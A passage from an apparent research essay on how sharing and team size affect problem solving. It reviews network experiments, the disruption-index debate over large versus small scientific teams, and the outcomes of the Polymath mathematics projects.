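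Derex and Boyd designed the game so that a group could not get past the third step if it abandoned one of the lines of work. Their result shows what sharing can do when progress depends on combining separate lines, but not how often real problems require this. Isolation didn't guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same line.

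Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, used a more realistic task and more skilled participants. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and asked them to choose which variables to include in a predictive model. One problem, about a large company's weekly sales, had 14 variables, giving 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible models. Each of eight trials compared a group in which everyone was connected with a group in which each person was connected to only four neighbours. Both groups had the same problem and starting models.

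In all eight trials, the sparsely connected group found a better model than the fully connected group. In four of them it found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. The fully connected groups led after the first round, when 64% of their members immediately copied the best model available. Members of both kinds of group spent the same amount of time trying new models, but those in the sparse network tried variations on a wider range of starting points.

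The rules probably contributed to this result. Players could change only one variable at a time, and the software undid any change that made the model worse. In practice, a statistician can temporarily accept a worse model to reach a better one. Brackbill and Centola say they wanted to represent settings where people are under pressure to improve at every step, and that relaxing such assumptions has led to conflicting results elsewhere.

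*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) reports an experiment that varied how often people saw each other's work. Groups of three looked for the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Each person made 17 attempts of up to 50 seconds. Some saw the other two people's latest routes before every new attempt, some before every third attempt, and some never.

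| Contact | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Occasional contact was no better than complete isolation for finding the shortest route, since the gap between them is small enough to be chance. But the average route was better with occasional contact than with none, and about as good as with constant contact. The person with the best route in a group also improved most when they saw the others' routes after a break, even though those routes were worse. The others' routes contained correct stretches that the leader's lacked, and there were more of these when everyone had been working separately.

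This benefit disappeared in a second set of trials, in which Bernstein and colleagues had the software save each person's best route so far and let them reload it with one click. Success rates were nearly identical, at 39.1% with constant contact, 39.3% with occasional contact and 38.1% with none. People who could go back to their best route explored less. Researchers keep notes and drafts, so the trials with saved routes may be more realistic, and their results give little reason to schedule breaks in contact.

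### Why constant sharing helps on some tasks and hurts on others

Much of the disagreement between these experiments probably comes from how easily a group can leave a mediocre answer once everyone has adopted it.

| Experiment | Arrangement that found the best answers | How to leave a mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and Lakhani | Constant sharing | Rewrite any part of the code |
| Mason and Watts | Faster networks | Jump to any other point on the map |
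| Derex and Boyd | Pairs with occasional visits | Develop the other line from an earlier stage, at a temporary loss |
| Brackbill and Centola | Sparse network | Improve one variable at a time, or copy someone with a better model |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Occasional contact or none | Change at least two parts of the route at once |

Derex and Boyd attribute their disagreement with Mason and Watts to a difference between the tasks. On the map, a group that had gathered around a poor spot could still find a better one with a single distant guess. In the virus game, distant guesses stopped helping once a group had advanced along one line. An earlier experiment by Mason and two colleagues, summarized in *Mandevillian intelligence*, fits the same pattern. The networks that spread information fastest did best when there was only one peak, so that every improvement led towards the best answer.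 *Learning along with others* (2013) likewise reports that the best network for passing on solutions changes systematically as good solutions become harder to find.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways, including the players' skill, their pay and what they were allowed to see. How people copy matters too. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, slow networks did better when people copied whichever contact was doing best, and fast networks did better when people copied the most common answer among their contacts. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, an experiment with a three-dimensional search task, also found that a group's effectiveness was not automatic but depended on how selectively its members followed others who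 were doing well.

Sharing facts can have a different effect from sharing answers. *Facts and Figuring* (2014), an earlier experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, asked 417 people to predict the details of a fictional terrorist attack. Players searched for clues, passed them to their neighbours and registered theories that their neighbours could see. In tightly clustered networks, players gathered a wider range of clues but proposed a narrower range of theories. A group working on a theoretical problem could apply this by circulating known results and counterexamples early, while letting people develop their own proposals for longer before sharing them. I know of no reason in the experiment to expect that this would fail for mathematics, but the task did not involve proving anything.

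### Problems where one right member is enough

In all the experiments in the last table, players could compare scores, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was good. Older research on groups examined what happens when there are no scores and members have to recognize a right answer themselves.

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave puzzles to people working alone and to groups of four. One puzzle was to get missionaries and cannibals across a river without ever letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. Across all the puzzles, individuals succeeded in 5 of 63 attempts and groups in 8 of 15. In 1955 Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon pointed out that groups could have an advantage even if discussion didn't help, because a group of four has four chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle. If the group adopts any right answer that a member finds, four people working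 separately at Shaw's overall rate for individuals would succeed about 28% of the time. Her groups did better than that, but there were only five of them, each attempting three puzzles.

Psychologists use the term "truth wins" for the assumption that a group always adopts a right answer. Later studies usually found that groups did no better than this assumption predicts, and often did worse.

It is harder for a group to beat the best of several people working separately than to beat the average person. In *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas*, members of five-person groups averaged 397 points on a repeated choice task, compared with 322 for people playing alone. This shows that seeing other people's choices helped players on average, but not that a group did better than the best of five people working separately.

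In a 2006 study, Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues gave groups and individuals a puzzle in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn, players proposed a sum in letters, were told the answer in letters, and guessed what one letter stood for. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of people working alone, but pairs did not. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. Groups of three or more proposed more complicated sums, which gave them more information per turn, so they were not just relying on their best member to find the answer.

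Laughlin also set out the conditions under which a group should adopt a right answer. Members must agree on a system of ideas for judging answers and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognize a right answer when they see it, and the member who is right needs the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. A river-crossing puzzle easily meets these conditions. A proposed solution to ELK fails the first because there is no agreed meaning of "know". A counterexample to an ELK strategy comes much closer to meeting the conditions, so a large group may be better at refuting strategies than at agreeing that one works.

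People can copy a correct answer from others without learning how to find one themselves. Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, asked 100 people three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. After a first attempt alone, most participants could see their neighbours' answers, but not whether these were right. Correct answers spread in three of the four networks, but seeing them did not improve people's first attempts at the next question. With only 20 people in each network and three questions, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. In *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* (Derex and Boyd, 2018), seeing other people's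 results both helped and hurt people's chances of working out a general rule, and those who learned from others needed more evidence to find it.

Groups can also gain by dividing the work. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Watts, Mao and Suri had 47 online teams of 1 to 32 people map reports of a natural disaster. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, but the largest teams still outperformed the same number of independent workers. Mapping splits easily into separate reports, so it resembles the Equational Theories Project more than the search for a definition.

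### How far these tasks are from theoretical research

None of these experiments compares a small group of experts with a large open crowd. Boudreau and Lakhani gave their groups the same size and mix of skill, and the network experiments also compared groups of equal size. These experiments therefore provide evidence about sharing, but little about how much ability matters compared with group size.

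The longest of these experiments lasted two weeks, which is enough time to write a good algorithm, but someone who wants to work on an open problem in number theory may need years just to learn what others have tried. If people put in less effort after a few days under some arrangement, it could do more harm over several years, or less if those who stay get better at using each other's work. The participants also had little to lose by sharing. Brackbill and Centola paid at most $10, and nobody's career depended on getting credit for a result.

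Most of the network experiments also restrict people to copying. A player can adopt a neighbour's route but cannot ask why the neighbour chose it or point out a mistake. Gowers expected mathematicians to gain from such exchanges, so these experiments may understate the value of open collaboration. *Copy or collaborate?*, a simulation study, separates copying from joint work. Its simulated groups did well by working together first and copying later, and one round of joint work was enough to make the fully connected network better than a sparse one. Testing this with people would require experiments that allow real conversation.

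A more serious difference is that participants in the experiments got immediate scores, while people working on conceptual problems may have only a colleague's opinion as feedback. In that case, a group that shares early may converge on whatever sounds most convincing, and a group that works separately may be unable to tell which of its answers to keep. The experiments don't show which problem would be worse.

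Finally, the experimenters decided in advance what counted as an answer. Participants chose among ingredients, variables or routes, and could not change the question. To study how theorists formulate problems, an experimenter could give several groups the same vaguely stated problem, let only some of them share drafts, and ask judges to rate the resulting formulations without knowing which group wrote them. The judges would probably disagree, so the experimenter would need enough groups to separate the effect of sharing from differences between judges.

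## What publication data show about team size

Unlike the experiments, publication data cover research that took years. Databases of papers list authors but do not show who saw the work before it was finished, so researchers have mainly used them to compare large teams with small ones.

### Teams have grown, even in mathematics

*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) found that research shifted from solo authors to teams in almost every field during the second half of the twentieth century. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over the same period.

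Mathematics followed the trend from a much lower base. By 2000, the share of mathematics papers with more than one author had risen from 19% to 57%, but the average number of authors had risen only from 1.22 to 1.84, and few papers had more than three. The cost of equipment can't explain much of this growth.

These figures end nine years before the first Polymath project. Even if they covered it, a count of names would list it as having a single author, because its participants published under a joint pseudonym.

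### The disruption index

Papers by teams also attract more citations, but a paper can be widely cited for opening a subject or for completing one. The best-known study of team size, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), tried to separate these two kinds of contribution by analysing more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014.

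They used the *disruption index*, which other researchers had designed for patents. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, as though it had replaced that work. It counts as developing if they cite it together with that work. The formula is

*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *n*ₖ is the number that cite its references but not the paper. *D* runs from −1 (developing) to 1 (disruptive).

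Suppose six later papers cite the paper but none of its references, two cite both the paper and one of its references, and two cite only its references. Then *D* is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

A 1987 paper that introduced a model of self-organized criticality scores 0.86, because most later authors cited it without citing its predecessors. A 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, which earned Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize, scores −0.58, because later authors nearly always cited its predecessors too. Wu and colleagues also asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developing papers. The papers named as disruptive averaged 0.215, and those named as developing averaged −0.011.

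Across papers, patents and software, disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Of single-authored papers, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, a finding that does not depend on the disruption index.

Wu and colleagues say that one of the two physics papers suggested a problem and the other solved one. If that is right, a proof of a famous conjecture might well count as development, so their result does not count against using a large team to look for one. The result would favour small teams for problems like ELK, where researchers still have to work out what the question is.

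### How large is the effect?

How much disruption falls with team size depends heavily on the units. As teams grow from 1 to 50 people, their papers fall by 70 percentiles when ranked by disruption. A 2017 preprint of the same study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, also estimated the change in the disruption score *D* itself, which runs from −1 to 1. Each extra author was associated with a drop of 0.00027, so nine extra authors would correspond to a drop of about 0.0024.

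Both descriptions can be accurate because most papers score very close to zero, where a tiny change in *D* moves a paper past millions of others. For example, review articles average −0.0009 (46th percentile) and the original articles they review average 0.0008 (77th percentile), a difference of 0.0017 in *D* and 31 percentiles in rank.

About two-thirds of the effect in the preprint remained when the researchers compared papers by the same person, which makes it less likely that the effect arises only because small teams attract a different sort of scientist. But the same person may work on a speculative idea with one colleague and on a big, predictable project with twenty. Wu and colleagues adjusted only broadly for topic, and no database records how risky a project looked when it began.

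Wu and colleagues also found that small teams with government funding were no more disruptive than large teams, which makes it harder to attribute disruption to size alone. They suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may expect them to be, or that a small team may be constrained by the plan it promised. If any of these explanations is right, disruption depends partly on the freedom to choose and change a problem, which small unfunded teams happen to have.

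### Long reference lists and missing ones

Suppose that the paper with a score of 0.4 had also cited a popular textbook. One of the six later papers that cited only the paper also cites the textbook, so it moves into the second group. Ninety papers that cite the textbook but not the paper join the third group. *D* falls to (5 − 3)/(5 + 3 + 92), or 0.02, although the paper's contribution has not changed.

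*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Large teams also tend to cite more, so comparisons between team sizes partly reflect the length of their reference lists.

Petersen and colleagues found a natural experiment in the journal *PNAS*, which introduced a longer, online-only format called *PNAS Plus*. Editors handled both formats alike, and the articles had similar numbers of authors and citations, but those in *PNAS Plus* had 39% more references. Their disruption scores were closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. This is good evidence that longer reference lists move scores towards zero. It does not by itself show that they turn disruptive papers into developing ones, since negative scores also move towards zero.

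Petersen and colleagues then adjusted for references, citations, journal and year in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015. After these adjustments, disruption rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between 2 authors and 25.

Missing references cause the opposite problem. If a database lists no references for a paper, *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found 972,161 papers with this score in the data Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk had used to claim that science was becoming less disruptive. A bug in plotting software had left these papers out of the published histograms. In a similar database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no listed references. When Holst and colleagues looked up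 100 of these papers, 93 did have references.

They questioned the decline over time, not the effect of team size. However, older papers have fewer authors and worse records, so the same error could make small teams look more disruptive in any analysis that pools many decades. The error probably isn't the main explanation for the team-size pattern, because later researchers still found it after removing every paper with fewer than five listed references.

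*Nature* published the critique in August 2026 under a milder title, which says such errors "can partially drive" the decline. Holst's university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reports that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied the same day. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, they still found a large decline using the critics' data and statistical model, and they found that a fifth of the works in those data were non-research items such as obituaries and children's books.

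Curry and Waltman (2026) say in *Disruption eruption* that the exchange has not settled the matter, and they partly blame closed data. Park and his co-authors were not allowed to share their records from Web of Science, a commercial database, so the critics had to use a different database. Wu and colleagues also took their papers from Web of Science.

### The argument over team size in 2025 and 2026

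Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from the first five years after publication. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced their result with a five-year limit, but found that the advantage of small teams returned when they counted citations over more than ten years. They found the same pattern in papers from 2005 alone. They argue that the work of small teams takes longer to win recognition.

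The length of the citation period cannot fully explain the difference in disruption scores between small and large teams. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million papers and found that small teams had higher scores whether they counted citations for two years or thirty. They then randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until every team size had the same distribution of reference-list lengths as solo-authored papers. After this adjustment, large teams had higher scores for every citation period.

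However, random deletion may favour large teams. If only 10 of a paper's 40 references survive, its closest predecessor has a one-in-four chance of being among them. Later papers that cite both the paper and that predecessor may then look as though they cite only the paper. A solo author's paper with just 10 references keeps them all, including its closest predecessor. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain, and call the exercise a diagnosis, not an estimate of cause and effect.

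They also proposed a new measure, 1D, which applies the formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. Average 1D rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Huang and Xie tested the measure on six lists of celebrated papers. A randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one 98% of the time on 1D, compared with 73% on *D*. For papers behind *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, the figure for *D* is 26%, below the 50% expected by chance.

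Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that 1D detects importance but not disruption. Their example is the paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, which followed an earlier demonstration with different atoms. It scores −0.59 against that earlier paper, but 0.89 and 0.96 against two little-cited papers on atom traps. Its average over all its references is 0.61, which makes a paper that extended someone else's breakthrough look highly disruptive.

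If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, the score against that reference is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8, even when all 100 papers that cite the reference also cite the paper. In general, a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper cannot produce a negative score. A heavily cited paper will therefore tend to have a high 1D score whether or not it displaced earlier work. This weakens the test against prize-winning papers, and it may also favour large teams, since their papers attract more citations.

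Lin and colleagues also compared papers that originally had the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Papers by teams, especially teams of ten or more, were more often among the 5% most strongly developing than solo papers were. This comparison avoids random deletion, but it supports only the half of the 2019 claim that says large teams produce more strongly developing work. It does not show that small teams produce more disruptive work.

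| Analysis | Treatment of reference lists | Result as teams grow |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | None in the main comparison | Disruption falls |
| Petersen and colleagues | Statistical adjustment, five years of citations | Disruption rises very slightly |
| Lin, Li and Wu | Same adjustment, more than ten years of citations | Disruption falls |
| Huang and Xie | Random deletion | Disruption rises |
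| Huang and Xie | One reference at a time | Disruption rises |
| Lin, Yang and Wu | Comparison of lists of equal length | Strongly developing papers become more common |

The two sides disagree on whether *D* depends on the length of the reference list. Huang and Xie find that *D* falls steeply as the list grows to about 30 references, while Lin, Yang and Wu find no consistent trend among teams of the same size. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) calls the debate about team size "not yet settled", and the two papers from 2026 have not settled it. Some critics reject the index altogether. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) do so in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a response to the index's use in an argument about mandatory retirement for academics.

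Large teams score lower on the original index, but the difference in *D* is small, and its direction depends on choices about which reasonable researchers disagree. This makes it a poor basis for arguing in favor of small expert groups.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

Large teams are also more likely to be hierarchical. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) measures hierarchy by the *L-ratio*, the share of a paper's authors who played a leading role. In a team of ten, the ratio is 0.1 if one person leads and 1 if everybody does. A solo author always scores 1, so comparing solo authors with large teams also means comparing flat teams with a mixture of flat and hierarchical ones.

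Most papers do not state who led the work. Xu and colleagues therefore checked their measure against papers that describe each author's contribution, and estimated the ratio for another 16.4 million papers. Hierarchical teams produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers gained more citations in the short term but had less influence in the long term. The same person was much more likely to produce disruptive work on a flat team than on a hierarchical team of the same size.

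Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore be an effect of hierarchy. However, part of this evidence relies on the disputed index, and a leader may choose a hierarchical team because a project is predictable enough to plan. The finding is also hard to apply to open projects. A Polymath project seems flat because nobody can give orders, but if three out of forty participants do most of the thinking, its L-ratio could be lower than that of an ordinary research group.

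### What author lists leave out

Publication data on team size cannot test Gowers's case for open collaboration because they don't show how openly people worked. Fifty employees working in private would look the same in all these data as fifty volunteers posting every idea online. A solo author who worked in secret would also look the same as one who discussed every lemma with colleagues.

Publication data also include few crowd-sized teams. Of the papers that Wu and colleagues analysed, 98% had ten or fewer authors. The published study gives no separate result for mathematics. It reports one for computer science, where the usual pattern did not appear, but its database covers only journals, and computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences.

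Finally, these rates are per published paper, so they leave out projects that never produced one. Suppose that solo researchers finish 10% of their projects and teams of ten finish 70%. If the 2019 figures hold for finished papers, 100 solo attempts would yield about 0.9 papers in the most disruptive 5%, and 100 team attempts would yield about 1.0. A team project would then be slightly more likely than a solo project to produce such a paper, despite the teams' much lower rate per paper, but the teams would have used ten times as many people.

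## The Polymath projects, 2009 to the present

Participants in the Polymath projects worked in blog comments that anyone can still read. Unlike databases of published papers, these comments record failed attempts and who shared what. Mathematicians proposed sixteen numbered projects between 2009 and 2018 and fully reached the stated goal in four.

### How the first project worked

Gowers ran the first project, Polymath1, under rules that pushed people to share ideas early. According to Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, the rules numbered twelve at first and fifteen in the official list. One barred participants from writing anything that required them to go away and calculate on paper. Rehmeyer (2010), in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, explains that comments were to be short and express a single idea, and that half-formed thoughts were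 particularly welcome. Gowers hoped for a solution with "no single individual having to think all that hard".

The density Hales–Jewett theorem is about a game like noughts and crosses in many dimensions. On a grid three squares wide, each square has an address made of the digits 1, 2 and 3, with one digit per dimension. A *combinatorial line* is the set of three squares you get by replacing at least one digit of an address with a wildcard, then setting all the wildcards to 1, then 2, then 3. In two dimensions, (1, \*) gives the row (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), and (\*, \*) gives the diagonal (1,1), (2,2), (3,3). The other diagonal is not a combinatorial line, because one digit rises while the other falls.

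According to the theorem, any set that contains a fixed percentage of the squares, however small, must contain a combinatorial line once the grid has enough dimensions. This holds for grids of any width. Participants worked out the largest sets with no line for grids of width three in up to six dimensions. Such a set can fill 6 of the 9 squares (67%) in two dimensions and 450 of the 729 (62%) in six. The theorem implies that this share approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows.

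Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved the theorem in 1991 with difficult methods from ergodic theory, the study of how changing systems behave in the long run. Gowers wanted a combinatorial proof, one that works directly with finite grids. The participants therefore knew that the theorem was true, and they had reason to expect a combinatorial proof because closely related theorems had one. Gowers's initial goal was modest: to find out whether one approach would work for grids of width three.

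The group ended up using a different approach, which it described in *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* under the joint pseudonym Polymath (2009). Suppose that a set fills 30% of a huge grid and contains no line. The proof finds a smaller grid inside the first where the set fills a noticeably larger share. The set still contains no line there, so the argument can start again. If every round adds at least one percentage point, the share passes 100% within 71 rounds, which is impossible, so the set must have contained a line. To find the smaller grid, the group first found a region with a simple structure in which the set was unusually dense. They then cut that region into small grids, and the set had to be about as dense in at least one of them as in the whole region.

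The argument for width three extended easily to every width, although the participants had expected wider grids to cause serious trouble, as had happened in earlier work on related theorems. The argument also gave the first explicit estimate of how many dimensions are enough. Other mathematicians have since built on the work. Tim Austin drew on some of the blog comments for a new ergodic proof, and *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) considerably simplifies the Polymath argument.

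### Who did the work

Accounts of Polymath1 give different figures, mostly because they count different things. Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February 2009 and announced a probable solution 37 days later, on 10 March. Writing it up took closer to six months. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, who set up the project's wiki, counted about 14 people with substantive contributions after the first week. Nielsen (2009) reports in *The Polymath project* that the project's timeline listed 23 people with notable contributions by 20 March. Rehmeyer reports 27 commenters in total. The computer scientists Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur analysed 1,228 comments, and Aron (2011), in *How to build the global mathematics brain*, puts the number of contributors at 39. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, refers to "thousands of comments", well above the 1,228 that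 Cranshaw and Kittur analysed.

According to Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010), a much smaller group of six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but Nielsen quotes him as saying that the number "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, but that almost all users contributed something highly influential. A comment's influence did not depend on its author's academic seniority. Jason Dyer, a schoolteacher in Arizona who could not follow all the advanced arguments, explored a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid. The puzzle did not relate to the theorem in the way he had suspected, but Aron reports that his work on it contributed significantly to the proof. The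 relay models predict this sort of help, in which a weaker solver makes progress where stronger ones are stuck. However, Cranshaw and Kittur studied one successful project, so they could not compare it with projects in which such comments led nowhere.

On harder problems, even fewer people seem to do most of the work. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other leading figure in Polymath1, also organized "mini-polymaths" on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of project and found that fewer people accounted for most of the activity in the research projects. They also tested whether readers could recognize the comments that participants had marked as highlights, and found that applied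 mathematics graduate students did only about as well as the best software.

Barany's study shows that an open project can select its participants without anyone refusing entry. The choice of problem excluded many people from Polymath1, and the project moved so fast that hardly anyone who did not already follow mathematical blogs could join in time. The blog format also favoured ideas that fit in a comment. Gowers and Tao had to keep summarizing the discussion, numbering the comments and dividing them into threads. Their judgements about which ideas were promising strongly shaped what others worked on. The project was therefore less like a crowd of equals than its rules suggest. Emmanuel Kowalski, a mathematician who joined a later project, thought Polymath1 had been closer to a standard collaboration that anybody was free to join at any time.

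### The sixteen projects

The Polymath wiki lists the following numbered projects. A result counts as meeting the goal only if the project itself achieved it.

| No. | Problem | Year | Outcome | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorial proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem | 2009 | Proof for grids of every width | Yes |
| 2 | Whether every "explicitly defined" Banach space contains one of the classical ones | 2009 | No answer | No |
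| 3 | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on paths along the edges of polyhedra | 2010 | No proof or counterexample | No |
| 4 | Faster way to find large primes without using randomness | 2009 | Modest partial result | No |
| 5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | 2010 | Stalled; Tao solved it in 2015 | No |
| 6 | Better bounds for Roth's theorem, on evenly spaced numbers | 2011 | No new bound | No |
| 7 | Hot spots conjecture for acute triangles, on how heat spreads | 2012 | Stalled; a separate paper used some of the ideas | No |
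| 8 | Smaller bound on gaps between primes | 2013 | Bound cut from 70,000,000 to 246 | Yes |
| 9 | New method for proving that computations are hard | 2013 | No new result of this kind | No |
| 10 | Better bounds for the sunflower lemma, on overlapping sets | 2015 | No new bound | No |
| 11 | Union-closed sets conjecture | 2016 | No proof | No |
| 12 | Rota's basis conjecture, on rearranging sets of vectors | 2017 | No proof | No |
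| 13 | How often random dice beat each other in a circle | 2017 | Proof for one natural model of random dice | Partly |
| 14 | Classification of homogeneous norms on groups | 2017 | Solved in five days | Yes |
| 15 | Smaller upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant | 2018 | Bound lowered to 0.22 | Yes |
| 16 | Simpler proof that colouring the plane takes at least five colours | 2018 | Participants found smaller examples and a simpler proof, and published separately | Partly |

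Four successes in sixteen is not necessarily a poor record, because everyone who had previously tried several of these problems had failed, and nobody knows how many private attempts also failed. Among the successes, Polymath1 looked for a new proof of a known theorem, while Polymath8 and Polymath15 tried to improve a numerical bound, so even a small improvement counted. None of the projects that set out to settle a well-known conjecture did so. According to Scientific American, Tao had warned in 2010 that the format might suit famous conjectures less well because experts already know all the approaches that don't work.

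### Gaps between primes

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Until 2013 nobody had proved this for any fixed difference. That May, Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, showed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000.

Zhang's argument used *admissible tuples*, lists of whole numbers that could in principle all become prime when the same number is added to each. For example, adding 5 to (0, 2, 6) gives 5, 7 and 11. The list (0, 2, 4) is not admissible because one of the three shifted numbers is always divisible by 3. Zhang proved that every admissible tuple of 3,500,000 numbers has infinitely many shifts containing at least two primes. Those two primes cannot be further apart than the first and last numbers in the tuple. Mathematicians could therefore lower the bound either by finding narrower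 tuples or by proving the result for shorter ones.

They began doing so within weeks, in blog comments and short papers, and then agreed to turn the effort into Polymath8. In *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), Tao describes the project as a kind of factory production line. Three groups improved the estimates behind Zhang's theorem and the way they fitted together, a fourth converted these improvements into a shorter tuple, and a fifth searched for the narrowest tuple of that length. Each group could work without mastering the rest, so no participant had to absorb everything in the eventual 163-page write-up during the research.

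| Result | Numbers in the tuple | Bound on the gap | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | One person |
| Polymath8, first phase | 632 | 4,680 | Open project |
| James Maynard | 105 | 600 | One person |
| Polymath8, second phase | 50 | 246 | Open project, including Maynard |

Maynard, who had recently been a graduate student, read some of the Polymath posts but avoided working on anything too close to the project. While revisiting ideas he had set aside months earlier, he found a simpler method that did not need Zhang's most difficult estimates. Tao, who was part of the open project, had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, so taking part evidently did not prevent someone from having the idea. Maynard then joined the second phase, whose participants improved his method and ran larger computations to reach a bound of 246. They had trouble using the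 estimates from the first phase to lower this bound, although those estimates did help with bounds on longer runs of primes.

The open project was very good at improving a method once somebody had found one. It also attracted results that might otherwise have gone unpublished. Philippe Michel and three colleagues had a better version of one of Zhang's estimates, and Michel writes in the same retrospective that they would never have dared to publish such a technical improvement without Polymath8. Andrew Sutherland, who worked on narrow tuples, credits the project's success partly to its famous problem, its simple measure of progress and its nearly independent parts. Few conceptual problems have both a simple measure of progress and parts that people can work on separately.

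### Stalled projects and later breakthroughs

The Erdős discrepancy problem concerns infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. A step size of 3, for example, means adding the 3rd, 6th and 9th terms and so on, up to some stopping point. The problem is whether, in every sequence, the total can be made as far from zero as one likes by choosing the step size and stopping point. In the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total of all the terms never exceeds 1, but every second term is −1, so a step size of 2 gives totals that fall without limit.

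Polymath5 began work on the problem in January 2010. Its participants used a computer to find a sequence of 1,124 terms in which every such total stayed between −2 and 2. They also showed, roughly speaking, that it was enough to study *multiplicative* sequences, in which the 6th term is the product of the 2nd and 3rd, and likewise for other products. Work had stopped by the end of 2012. In September 2015 Tao, who had taken part in the project, solved the problem by combining the reduction to multiplicative sequences with new results in number theory. A reader, Uwe Stroinski, had suggested the connection in a comment on Tao's blog.

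The project therefore failed at its stated goal but supplied part of the solution. Tao knew the reduction because he had worked on it, so he did not need the public archive. The archive is more useful to people who did not take part. Stroinski's suggestion shows how an outsider can help when an expert discusses current work in public.

Polymath11, which Gowers launched in January 2016 to work on the union-closed sets conjecture, had less effect on later work. The conjecture concerns finite collections of sets in which the union of any two sets is also in the collection. It says that some element belongs to at least half of the sets, unless the collection contains only the empty set. The project ended after a year without a proof. In November 2022 Justin Gilmer, a researcher at Google, showed in a single-author paper that some element must belong to at least 1% of the sets. Nobody had previously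 proved this for any fixed percentage.

Gilmer's argument uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. Choosing a set from the collection with every set equally likely gives the highest possible entropy. If two sets are chosen independently in this way and combined, the result is also in the collection, so its entropy cannot be higher. But if an element appears in a small share *p* of the sets, it appears in the combined set with probability 2*p* − *p*², so its presence is harder to predict. Gilmer showed that if every element were in less than 1% of the sets, these effects would add up and give the combined set more entropy than is possible.

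For a single element, the effect lasts until 2*p* − *p*² reaches 1 − *p*, at *p* = (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. Within weeks, several mathematicians proved that the conjecture holds with 38.2% in place of 50%. Gilmer's proof does not depend on any result from Polymath11. The argument takes only a few pages, but able people missed it during a year of public discussion, and others working privately had missed it for much longer.

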